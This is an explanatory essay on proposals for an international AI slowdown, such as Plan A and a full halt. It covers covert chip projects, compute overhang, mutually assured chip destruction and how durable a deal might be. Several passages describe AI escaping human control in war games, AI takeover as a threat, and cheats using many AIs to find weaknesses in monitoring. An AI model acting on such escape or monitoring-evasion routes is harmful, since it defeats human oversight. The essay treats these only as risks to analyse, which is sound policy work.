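One of the scenario's authors called this idea plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried about covert projects. Where advanced computing is scarce, 100,000 hidden chips would give a country a much larger advantage than under Plan A. By 2040 such a project might have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times as efficient and be close to automating AI research, while everyone else was still negotiating how to restart. The participant replied that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use and that spies would probably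 discover the project. Even a very capable secret AI would find it harder to seize power without a large robot economy to take over. Chip failure could matter a great deal because a covert project couldn't replace its chips, but neither side offered much evidence on how long carefully used chips last.

### Whether a halt is simpler and more stable

Plan A also includes a long halt, but only once AI reaches the level of top human experts. Kokotajlo considers AI at that level strong enough to transform the economy. Supporters of an immediate halt disagree with him about whether the world should build such systems first.

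Supporters of a halt argue that it requires much less judgement than a managed slowdown, in which regulators must repeatedly decide whether a more capable system would be safe, and one bad decision could be irreversible. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so stopping well before then is safer. The participant who wanted to dismantle the chip industry imagined an American regulator with 200 employees trying to evaluate a foreign training technique while handling complaints about bias and the environment. He expected such regulators to slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and trusted governments more to control physical objects such as factories.

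Like Plan A, a halt has to restrict research, so it is less simple than it first appears. But it is easier for regulators, who only have to decide whether a project would advance AI. Under Plan A, they must also decide whether that advance is safe.

Supporters of a managed slowdown doubt that a halt would last, because companies and countries would give up the benefits of better AI every year and might become more tempted to leave the agreement. Under Plan A, they would receive some of those benefits during the slowdown. A managed slowdown also lets governments adjust the speed of open projects to stay ahead of covert ones. If legal development stops completely, a covert project that continues will eventually overtake it. Kokotajlo accepts that this advantage is limited, because covert projects would probably steal from the open ones and speed up with them.

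A halt would also have to last longer to produce the same amount of safety research. Kokotajlo doubts that people could solve alignment in a decade without help from AI. He therefore thinks a halt at today's level would mean waiting for decades, and he expects the agreement to fail before then.

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects the premise that AI researchers would provide this help. He thinks people and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. In his view, an honest AI would likely tell them that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and they would probably continue anyway. Scher and colleagues add that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. If they are right, a managed slowdown brings the world closer to a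 dangerous system and produces little useful research.

The disagreement about AI's usefulness matters more than the one about simplicity. If expert-level AI can do alignment research that people can check, five years with it could be more useful than several decades without it. If it can't, the only benefit of building it is economic. Nobody has built such a system yet, so the evidence on both sides is weak.

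The stability of each agreement is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo's group asked many people which plan was politically more realistic and concluded that nobody knew. People in Washington understood what was possible now but were bad at predicting what would be possible after AI had changed politics.

Governments could begin without settling the dispute, because both approaches require them to find the world's AI chips, monitor their use and initially stop large training runs (for six months under Plan A). They would have to choose between the approaches once the monitoring worked and companies asked to resume training. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

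The shortest delays that supporters claim for these options are mostly leads, which end when a rival catches up. Most of the longest are the intended lengths of agreements, which would last that long only if governments kept enforcing them.

| Who must act | Mechanism | Claimed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | Spends its lead on safety (Greenblatt's Plan C) | 2–9 months |
| US government | Pauses American companies | About 6 months until a Chinese company catches up |
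| US government | Limits research and training to 20% of companies' compute | Progress 25–50% slower |
| US government | Secures time for safety work (Greenblatt's Plan B) | 1–3 years |
| US and China | Pause together without enforcing it elsewhere | About 2 years until another developer catches up |
| International agreement | Slow, controlled transition (Greenblatt's Plan A) | About 10 years |
| US and China, then most other countries | Ban on rapid automated research and a rising ceiling on capability (Plan A) | 10 years |
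| US, China and US allies | Dismantle the chip industry | 10–20 years to rebuild it |
| International agreement | Restricts chips while algorithms improve (Plan A*) | 15–30 years |
| International agreement | No new AI systems (Plan S) | More than 25 years in the version that the Lightcone collaborator prefers |
| Global coalition led by the US and China | Limits on training and research (Scher and colleagues) | Potentially decades, until superintelligence is safe to build |

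## Whether an agreement would be reached and how long it would hold

Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years if governments adopted it and kept to it throughout. Its designers put the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. They think such a deal would then have about an even chance of lasting ten years without breaking down or seriously weakening. On those figures, the expected delay is closer to one year than to ten.

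### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The United States and China are talking about the risks of AI, but not about slowing it down. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

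When Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. The two leaders also agreed on a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before they met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to help the two countries prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and alert each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

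In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* attributes the news to a television interview with Bessent. Xi reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons with Joe Biden in 2024, but little further cooperation followed before this year.

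None of this limits AI development. Both leaders have resisted calls to slow it, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. The September talks also left out sales of advanced chips, which the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the "crown jewels" of American technology. Any serious slowdown would have to cover those chips. The talks could still modestly help a later deal. Greer said most governments have no AI department, so officials don't know whom to call when something goes wrong.

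Trump's position moved a little in the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen later that month, he said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed watching, but he rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

Other governments want more, but they can't slow the leading developers without the US and China. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.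 They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

AI companies have gone further than the two governments, at least in public statements. In July more than a thousand of their employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the request. But the companies endorsed only developing the tools, and they could later disagree about when to use them. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the two countries needn't wait for new technology, because they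 could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies now.

### The chance of a deal

The range of 5% to 20% is a judgement, and it covers anything that resembles Plan A, including weaker deals. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a major deal with China seems unlikely to him, and so does any rule that makes AI companies go much slower than they could. The estimate may change, since he has already changed his mind about how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare.

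Some critics think there may be no deal that both countries would accept. They argue that China might agree to equality in AI but not to permanent second place, and that the US would refuse to give up its lead. Plan A offers each side part of what it wants. Transparency and the common ceiling would let China catch up in capability, while the US would keep its lead in compute and could run more copies of the permitted systems. China probably would not regard that as equality, since under Plan A much of a country's economic growth would come from the number of AIs it could run.

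The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, thinks China understands that it is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them, and would benefit most by slowing everyone else while speeding up its own development. This is a good reason to insist on verification, but a weaker reason to refuse a deal that includes it.

Kokotajlo accepts that China has little reason to sign at present. He thinks its leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and expect to win in the long run. They might change their minds if they saw more incidents of AI escaping control, or if they concluded that superintelligence was only a few years away and America's advantage in compute would last until then. He suspects the US would be more reluctant than China, because a country in the lead is more likely to think things are going well.

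Kokotajlo gives three reasons for the leader to stop, and thinks each could persuade someone who rejects the other two. The first is that AI might escape human control. The second is that, if it didn't, whoever commanded it might become a dictator, and even a president who hoped to be that person could lose to the head of an AI company. The third is that other countries might start a war rather than wait to become powerless. These reasons should appeal to almost everyone except the few who expect to end up in charge, but those few would have a large say in the decision.

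Smuggled chips could prevent an agreement even if the US and China both wanted one. If China doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding any, and the US would have no reason to take its word. Kokotajlo thinks the US should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them, because badly enforced controls encourage smuggling.

The best argument for taking an international agreement seriously is that governments sometimes change course quickly. The June order against Anthropic came from an administration that had opposed almost all AI regulation. The AI Futures Project has also seen such reversals in the roughly 100 war games it has run, most of which begin a few months before AI research is automated. In many of them, the US and China eventually agreed to shut down their data centres, usually after an AI had escaped. A deal that late would buy very little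 delay, so the chance of a useful deal is lower than the chance of any deal.

### How long a deal might last

In a supplement to *AI 2040*, one member of the AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or significantly degrade in its first ten years. This figure can't be calculated from data because no comparable agreement has ever existed. The group's war games also suggest that an agreement could fail. In roughly two of about ten exercises on Plan A, a new American administration lifted the limits. That is less than half, but real governments would have to keep the limits in place for a full decade.

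Kokotajlo considers a breakdown of the agreement the second most likely way for Plan A to fail, after mistakes by regulators. Case-by-case bargaining would give the countries many occasions to quarrel, and a dispute unrelated to AI could also cause a breakdown. If China and the US fought over Taiwan, they might stop letting each other inspect their data centres, and each would then fear that the other had started racing.

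The risk of collapse would probably change over the decade. Leaving should do more economic damage as economies come to depend on the chips built under the deal, which the countries would destroy if it collapsed. Better verification would also make it easier for honest governments to show that they were complying. But progress on alignment could weaken the deal. Kokotajlo describes a case in which, after several years of real progress, American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely, and a new president lets them try. Other countries aren't convinced, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies to stop it, so the US goes ahead and they hope it turns out well.

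### What arms control suggests

New START, which the US and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, according to the Quincy Institute. It took effect in 2011 and ran for 12 years, longer than Plan A would need, before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired three years later. The Atlantic Council (2026) judges that it largely worked but was a "hollow shell" after the suspension.

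An AI agreement could degrade as New START did in its last three years, when Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits but American inspectors could no longer check. Losing inspections is tolerable for a while with nuclear weapons, because a few extra warheads make little difference to a country that already has more than a thousand. An AI agreement would be much less safe without inspections, because a country could use its chips to serve customers one month and to start an intelligence explosion the next.

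The nuclear deal with Iran lasted a much shorter time. Iran and six world powers agreed to it in July 2015, and it took effect in January 2016. The US withdrew in May 2018 under a new president, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping its commitments. Verification can reassure a government that the other side isn't cheating, but it doesn't stop a government from deciding that it no longer likes the deal.

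Officials measured the delay from the Iran deal in "breakout time", which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Obama administration estimated that the deal lengthened this from two or three months to at least a year. After the US left the deal, Iran gradually abandoned the limits, and in early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put breakout time at about 12 days.

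Breakout time measures how much warning other countries would have if Iran tried to build a bomb, which is different from how long the deal delayed one. The deal added at least nine months of warning. Nobody knows how many years it postponed an Iranian bomb, because nobody knows whether Iran would have built one. Similarly, an AI slowdown could hold for nine years and still leave the world only months from superintelligence when it collapsed, particularly if AI had reached the level of top experts by then.

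An estimate that an agreement has a 50% chance of lasting ten years is consistent with both precedents. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, the agreement would have about a one in seven chance of ending as early as the Iran deal did, and a somewhat less than even chance of lasting as long as New START did before its suspension. But with only two cases, an estimate of 30% or 70% would fit almost as well.

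The National Institute for Public Policy objects to comparing AI agreements with arms control. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete through their supply of chips, factories and skilled people. The objection is strong against an agreement that tried to count AI systems, because anyone can copy them, but weaker against one that counted chips. Even then, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, and no nuclear treaty has required that kind of monitoring across a whole industry.

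### Covert projects

A country could stay in the deal and secretly break it. Members of the AI Futures Project give several figures for this risk, but these measure different things and so are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 1% | Share of the world's AI compute that is outside large data centres |
| 1.5% | Share of existing chips that governments would fail to find |
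| 0.5% | Median estimate of the share of world compute that a competent Chinese covert project could divert (80% interval: 0.1% to 1.4%) |
| About 10% | Chance that a covert project reaches the level of top experts before 2040 without anyone detecting it |
| About 20% | One author's overall estimate of the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other countries to act |

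The 1.5% figure, from Astral Codex Ten, is the larger of the two estimates of hidden compute because it includes all the chips that inspectors miss, whoever has them, and a covert project could gather only some of those. The two risk estimates differ partly because the 20% also covers projects that other countries discover but can't easily stop. The author who gave the 20% figure thinks that a covert American project could probably divert a similar share to a Chinese one, though the group has studied the American case less closely.

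In the group's story, a covert Chinese project would need more than ten years to do what the open companies were about to do in one, mostly because it has much less compute. It has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. If a leading company could reach superintelligence in a year, a project with a thirtieth of its compute and the same methods would need 30 years.

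Better algorithms would shorten the time a covert project needs. A fixed stock of hidden chips with a thirtieth of a leading company's compute could do as much after about eight years as that company's chips could at the start if algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year, or after about three years if they became three times as efficient each year. The group's estimate that a covert project would need somewhat more than a decade therefore depends heavily on whether the deal slows algorithmic progress. More efficient algorithms would also increase the number of possible cheats, since a company might eventually need few enough chips to hide them.

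Plan A makes this problem worse in one respect by requiring companies to publish their research. One of the scenario's authors estimates that covert projects could use about 38% of the progress made under full transparency. If governments instead isolated the auditors and their findings from the outside world, the share would fall to about 7%, but outside researchers could then hardly check whether the permitted projects were safe. The author thinks openness is worth the risk as long as algorithms improve slowly.

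The estimates assume that governments adopt the deal about a year before AI can automate coding, and that any diversion of chips begins a year before the deal. If governments waited until an intelligence explosion was under way, a covert project would start with much more capable AI and have less left to do. On Kokotajlo's median forecast, a deal in 2029 would be too late for the more reassuring estimates to apply.

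Kokotajlo argues that anyone who fears a covert project would succeed quickly should fear the uncontrolled path even more. If a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with far more compute, could do it in a few months. This is a sound argument for having some deal, but it also means that a deal would buy the least time in the cases where the explosion would be fastest. An agreement could hold for a decade if research needs a lot of compute, but if it doesn't, a covert project might catch up in only a couple of years.

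### The delay to expect

Suppose a deal has a 50% chance of failing within ten years and the risk is the same every year. The yearly risk is then about 6.7%, and the average time the deal is in force during the decade is

10 × (1 − 0.5) / ln 2 ≈ 7.2 years

If an agreement has a 5% to 20% chance of being reached, and each year it is in force delays superintelligence by a year, the expected delay is about 0.4 to 1.4 years. The table gives the expected delay for other chances of failure.

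| Chance of failure within ten years | Average time in force | Expected delay with a 5% chance of a deal | Expected delay with a 20% chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.7 years | 0.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 7.2 years | 0.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 75% | 5.4 years | 0.3 years | 1.1 years |

The expected delay depends much more on the chance of reaching a deal than on the deal's durability. Halving the risk that a deal collapses, from 50% to 25%, increases the expected delay by about a fifth, whereas doubling the chance of reaching a deal doubles it. Durability still matters, because a deal that collapses may leave the world worse off than before, which the calculation doesn't include.

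The average of 7.2 years in force assumes, for convenience, that the risk of failure is constant. If every failure came in the first weeks, the average would be about five years, and if every failure came in the last weeks, almost ten. The expected delay could therefore be anything from three months to two years on the same estimates. Adding an independent 20% risk that a covert project overtakes the deal lowers the 7.2-year average to about 6.5, or by less if that risk comes mostly towards the end of the decade. However, the 50% risk of failure includes deals that weaken without collapsing, which might still slow AI somewhat.

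The average also combines very different outcomes. On these figures, there is an 80% to 95% chance of no deal, and so no delay from one, and only a 2.5% to 10% chance of the full ten years. The average is still useful for comparing policies. A purely American limit on research compute might delay progress by about eight months, so it would need a better than even chance of adoption to match even the lower estimate for an international deal, and it would fall short of the upper estimate even if adoption were certain. The two policies are compatible, though. If the US regulated its own companies first and this made China twice as likely to agree, the expected delay from a deal would double, however quickly the American rule lost its effect.

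## How a failed slowdown could make the explosion faster

If Plan A collapsed after a few years, countries could resume the race with far more chips than they had when they stopped (a compute overhang). A slowdown can also create a software overhang, a stock of methods that researchers have discovered but companies are not allowed to use. Either overhang would shorten an intelligence explosion that began after the collapse.

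AI has already benefited from a similar build-up of chip-making capacity. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, chipmakers were producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and their factories could easily switch to new designs. This capacity helped the world's supply of AI compute grow a thousandfold in little more than four years, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

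Opponents of a pause cited overhang in the 2023 debate. One of them noted that most proposals, including the open letter, restricted training but left companies free to develop better chips. Chip performance per dollar had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much compute after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, companies could immediately train much more powerful models. Lifting it gradually would help, but the critic doubted that politicians would stick to a careful schedule.

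Plan A would create a much larger overhang, because companies would not only design better chips but also build enormous numbers of them.

### From a year to a day

Tom Davidson calculated the effect in July 2026, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, where "dry tinder" is his name for the overhang. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030, reaching about 100 times its 2030 level by the start of 2033. Growth then slows, but compute still increases roughly another hundredfold by 2040.

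The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase therefore makes it 25 times as fast, and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it 625 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

The results depend heavily on the factor of five, which is itself a forecast.

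| Speed-up from each tenfold increase in compute | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| 3x | 6 weeks | 4–5 days |
| 5x (AI Futures Project's estimate) | 2 weeks | 14 hours |

Daniel Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a rough estimate that if companies were a year from superintelligence in 2029, the extra compute might put them only a month away in 2033.

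The 14-hour figure is hard to believe, because more chips can't speed up every step. A company can run more week-long experiments at once, but it still has to wait a week for the results. Suppose such waiting took up 5% of a one-year explosion, or about 18 days. The explosion would then take about a month in 2033 and about 19 days in 2040, even if compute sped up everything else as much as Davidson assumes. AI might find ways around some of these delays, but it could finish in a day only if it avoided almost all of them on the first attempt. The overhang would still be dangerous if it shortened the explosion to a month.

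The software overhang could shorten the explosion further. The Consortium would forbid methods it considered too dangerous, but companies would already have published them. A country that left the deal could start using all of them almost immediately.

More companies and countries would also be able to cheat. In 2030 only a few companies could start an intelligence explosion, but by the late 2030s many companies and countries would have enough chips and good enough software. The chips would be declared and in licensed data centres, so a cheat would only have to hide what it was using them for. If a rival could reach superintelligence within a week or two, a government that suspected a rival of trying might feel it had to start first. The overhang could therefore make the deal's failure more likely as well as more dangerous.

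### Later but faster

A failed pause can delay superintelligence and still leave people less time to deal with it. Suppose that at the start of 2030, AI is nearly able to automate AI research, and superintelligence would follow a year later. Governments then halt AI progress but let companies keep building data centres, as they would under Plan A.

| | AI can automate AI research | Superintelligence | Calendar delay | Transition time |
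|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | January 2030 | January 2031 | – | 1 year |
| Pause fails after 3 years | January 2033 | January 2033 | 2 years | 2 weeks |
| Pause fails after 10 years | January 2040 | January 2040 | 9 years | 14 hours |

The three-year pause delays superintelligence by only two years because the explosion that follows is almost a year shorter. A shorter pause loses a larger share of the delay. If the pause failed after one year, companies would have five times as much compute and the explosion would be about three times as fast. It would take four months instead of twelve, so superintelligence would arrive only four months later than without the pause.

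People would still have the safety research from the pause. If three years had been enough to solve the main problems of alignment, a two-week transition might be less dangerous than a one-year transition without that research. But people would have almost no chance to correct mistakes during a two-week transition. A regulator that needs a month to examine a new model could complete 12 examinations in a year-long explosion but could not finish one in two weeks.

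### How dangerous the alternative was

Whether a slowdown is worth the risk of a faster explosion depends on how dangerous the uncontrolled path already was. If that path were 99% likely to cause human extinction, even an explosion 100 times as fast could raise the risk by at most one percentage point. Davidson contrasts this with a world where a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%. There, the overhang could supply the missing compute and cause an explosion.

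Companies would also build many chips without a deal, but they would use them for research as they built them, so progress would be spread over the years in which the chips arrived. Under Plan A, chips would build up while the deal restricted how companies could use them. If the deal then collapsed, companies could use all the accumulated chips for research at once.

Whether a deal that might collapse is worth making depends heavily on the risk without one. Suppose a deal has an even chance of collapsing, as one of Plan A's designers estimates for the first ten years, and leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe if it holds. If the uncontrolled path carried a 90% risk, the deal would lower the overall risk to 52.5% even if every collapse ended in catastrophe. If the uncontrolled path carried a 10% risk, the deal would lower the overall risk only if a collapse had less than a 15% chance of ending in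 catastrophe.

Most of Plan A's designers lean pessimistic about the uncontrolled path. One of them puts the chance of a great future at 20% without a slowdown and 95% if Plan A goes well. On those figures, a deal with a 50% chance of holding would give at least a 47.5% chance of a great future, even if a collapse ruled one out. But the same designer warns that a badly managed slowdown could be worse than none, partly because of the overhang. Someone who thought the uncontrolled path was fairly safe would have a much stronger reason to reject Plan A unless the overhang could be removed.

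### Destroying the new chips

Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, tries to solve this by making sure the chips would not survive if the deal collapsed. Countries deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which the US can destroy the chips China has added since signing and China can destroy the American ones. Other researchers had earlier proposed a related kind of deterrence, in which states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI.

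The plan gives the US and China two ways to disable each other's chips. The chips would need a regular coded message from the rival country to keep working, so the rival could shut them down by withholding it. This would be bloodless, but governments might fear that someone had found a way around it, so each country would also build new data centres within the rival's reach. The US would build in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada, next to the US.

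Kokotajlo's main reason for putting data centres in third countries is to avoid a world war. Many American data centres are in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, and a Chinese missile attack there could easily start a world war. If China tried to seize data centres in Mongolia, he expects that the American staff would destroy the chips to prevent their capture. The economic damage would be huge, but few people would have to die.

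The new data centres also have to be close to the rival. If they were far from both countries, the owner might be able to defend them, the two sides might fight over them, or the rival might decide that an attack was too much trouble. Each country would keep a smaller reserve of chips, about the size of its stock before the deal, that the other could not threaten. If everything worked, both would return to roughly the compute they had in 2030.

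To return to the 2030 level of compute, countries would have to destroy 99% of the world's compute if they acted in 2033, and 99.99% if they acted in 2040. If 1% survived in 2040, the world would still have 100 times as much compute as in 2030, and on Davidson's figures an explosion would take two weeks.

Countries would also have to destroy the factories that make the chips, or a country that cheated could soon replace the chips. By the late 2030s, robots might be able to rebuild those factories quickly, so countries would have to destroy the robots too. Plan A puts the factories and robots in special economic zones within the rival's reach. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

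Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A treats the host countries, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Kokotajlo says that other countries could host the data centres instead, and that many would welcome the chance. A country like Mongolia, which has no AI industry, could ask for part ownership of the data centres or the right to see what happens in them. But a host could also destroy the data centres, and Kokotajlo accepts that negotiations over who gets the power to destroy them could fail.

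### Whether countries would carry out the threat

Mutual destruction works only if countries notice a violation in time. If an explosion takes two weeks and inspectors take several days to notice it, the cheat may be well on the way to superintelligence by then. It may also have copied its best models and methods to a safe place, which would put it ahead in the race to rebuild. Davidson thinks reliable detection would be very difficult, especially if a cheat could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. He suggests training AI systems everywhere to refuse such work, though researchers trying to strengthen the monitoring would need to study the same weaknesses.

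Kokotajlo proposes research transparency to address this. If auditors visited only once a month, a company could start an intelligence explosion as soon as they left. Under Plan A, data centres would publish records of their research as it happened, and rival companies and foreign governments would have strong reasons to read them. This should expose a company that openly did something dangerous. It would help less against a company that falsified its records, because detection would then depend on monitoring equipment that engineers have not yet perfected.

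The rival must also be able to act within days. An owner that planned to cheat could prepare to defend its data centres or disable the mechanism that lets the rival shut down its chips. Keeping the owner's armed forces out of the host country would make the data centres harder to defend. More participants would complicate the arrangement. If Europe became a leading AI power, its data centres would probably be divided between places the US could reach and places China could reach. The US would then have to trust China to destroy some of them, and could not stop China and Europe from starting an intelligence explosion together.

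Davidson worries most that countries would be able to destroy the chips but choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but under Plan A that fear could protect a country that broke the deal. If the US cheated and China destroyed American data centres, the US would destroy Chinese ones. China could avoid that loss by doing nothing or joining the race. Nvidia's successful lobbying against US export controls on its chips gives some idea of how hard companies would resist losing most of the economy. A government that hesitated for a few days could act too late.

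Kokotajlo replied to this objection on 80,000 Hours. He agrees that the consequences would be severe but thinks they should be, because governments would otherwise threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. Governments should accept those consequences only to prevent something worse. They would have more than one reason to do so, because a country that felt sure its rival's AI was under control could still fear that the rival would use it to conquer the world.

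He concedes that countries might let a violation pass if progress on alignment had made it look fairly safe. He considers even this better than the present course, because people would have had several years to learn about AI and criticise the safety evidence. That is a reasonable defence of the years before the collapse. But a government might also let a violation pass only because it judged the danger to be smaller than the cost of destroying its own economy, and that cost rises every year as the economy comes to depend on the chips. The threat would therefore become less credible as the overhang became more dangerous.

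Davidson suggests that, as the overhang grows, highly reliable AI systems should take over the decision from people and destroy the data centres if they detect a violation. This would make the threat much more credible, but it would also raise the risk of an attack over a false alarm. Friedman argues that vulnerable data centres create an incentive to strike first, or to destroy them quickly during a false alarm. Countries can hide nuclear weapons in submarines that would survive a surprise attack, so they can wait for better information. Neither side could protect its new data centres in this way, and an automatic system would leave leaders no time to discover that the alarm was false.

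### Advancing through software instead

Davidson's alternative, like Plan A*, restricts chips instead of algorithms. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software, which would avoid most of the overhang.

Better software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so it may not be obvious why it would cause less of an overhang. The model of the feedback loop offers an explanation. If C is the stock of chips and research labour is proportional to A × C, the growth of software efficiency becomes

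growth rate of A = constant × (A × C)^λ / A^β = constant × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

More chips add labour without using up ideas, whereas better software adds labour but leaves only harder improvements to find, which cancels part of the gain. Setting λ to 0.7 reproduces the AI Futures Project's estimate that a tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion five times as fast. Setting β to 0.5 keeps the ratio of λ to β close to the value Chan and colleagues use. With these numbers, a hundredfold increase in chips makes an explosion 25 times as fast, while a hundredfold improvement in software makes it only about 2.5 times as fast. The one-year explosion would take two weeks with the extra chips and about five months with the better software.

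Five months is still short, but companies probably couldn't add much hardware in that time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that every tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. On current trends, a company would have a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Robots might eventually build clusters much faster, but a world that had banned new factories would probably have fewer robots.

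Davidson accepts that Plan A has the advantage on safety. Its growing stock of chips lets developers accept a large safety tax and keep using models that reason in readable text, instead of switching to more efficient designs that don't. With a fixed stock of chips, a tenfold safety tax would slow developers down tenfold for as long as it applied.

Davidson replies that people will eventually have to make the more efficient designs safe anyway, because otherwise those designs will be a permanent software overhang. Very capable AI with readable reasoning would help solve this problem under Plan A, while weaker AI would have to do it under his alternative, but with less danger of a sudden explosion in the meantime. He acknowledges that aligned AI might be able to enforce a ban on the riskier designs indefinitely.

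Software is also much easier to steal than a data centre, so covert projects could copy most of the progress made under Davidson's plan. He suggests improving security, favouring methods that work only at large scale, and designing software and chips together so that the best software runs badly on other hardware. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains in efficiency depended on scale, which gives some hope for the second measure. Better security would be awkward to combine with Plan A's rule that companies publish their research.

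Kokotajlo and Davidson each claim that their approach is easier to reverse, but they mean different things. Kokotajlo wants to be able to undo progress, which is possible with chips but not with algorithms. Davidson wants governments to be able to change their plan as they learn more. Governments that began with software and found new designs too hard to align could start building data centres, though this would take a while. If they began with hardware and found that they couldn't detect violations reliably, they would have to persuade people to give up extremely valuable data centres and factories.

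The advantage Kokotajlo describes disappears if countries would refuse to destroy the chips when the time came. So Davidson's argument for starting with software is fairly strong for anyone who shares his doubts about mutual chip destruction, particularly in the early years, when nobody has tested the monitoring. It is weaker if covert projects are hard to find or if methods that work only at scale are rare. Davidson himself only leans towards starting with software.

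### What happens to China's position

The overhang would also change who was likely to win a race after the deal. Before the deal, the US has about 80% of the world's compute and China about 8%. Under Plan A, the American share falls to 35% by 2040 and the Chinese share rises to 20%, with 45% elsewhere. China therefore goes from a tenth of American compute to more than half. It also catches up in algorithms, because companies publish theirs.

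If the deal failed and nobody destroyed the new chips, China would start the race in a much stronger position than it has now. If countries did destroy them, China would again have about a tenth as much compute as the US, but it would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought considers it very plausible that China's industrial strength would then let it overtake the US. Davidson thinks this would be dire because he expects a decisive Chinese victory would probably end in rule by a single global dictator.

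The change in compute also gives China a reason not to destroy the chips. If both countries' chips were destroyed, China would lose most of its gains on the US, so it might prefer to race even if the US had cheated first.

Davidson does not consider this a decisive objection. He thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover much more than it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance, but he would prefer a version that better preserved the present balance. Such a version might be harder to agree on, since the chance to catch up is one of the few things Plan A offers China. A ban on new data centres would have the same drawback, because it would fix China's share of compute at about 8% while the deal lasted.

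## Why a slowdown could feel like acceleration

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China are holding AI back by 2031. 80,000 Hours quotes the scenario's description of that year: "Although it's supposed to be a slowdown, it doesn't feel like one." To people living through it, the period would feel less like a slowdown than any other in history.

Both halves of the quotation can be true because they rest on different comparisons. People judge speed by comparing this year with last year, but whether AI has slowed down depends on what would have happened without the agreement, which nobody can observe. Suppose AI does 5% of a country's work in 2030 and 10% in 2031, but would have done 60% in 2031 without an agreement. AI would be doing a sixth of the work it would otherwise have done, yet people would have seen its share double in a year.

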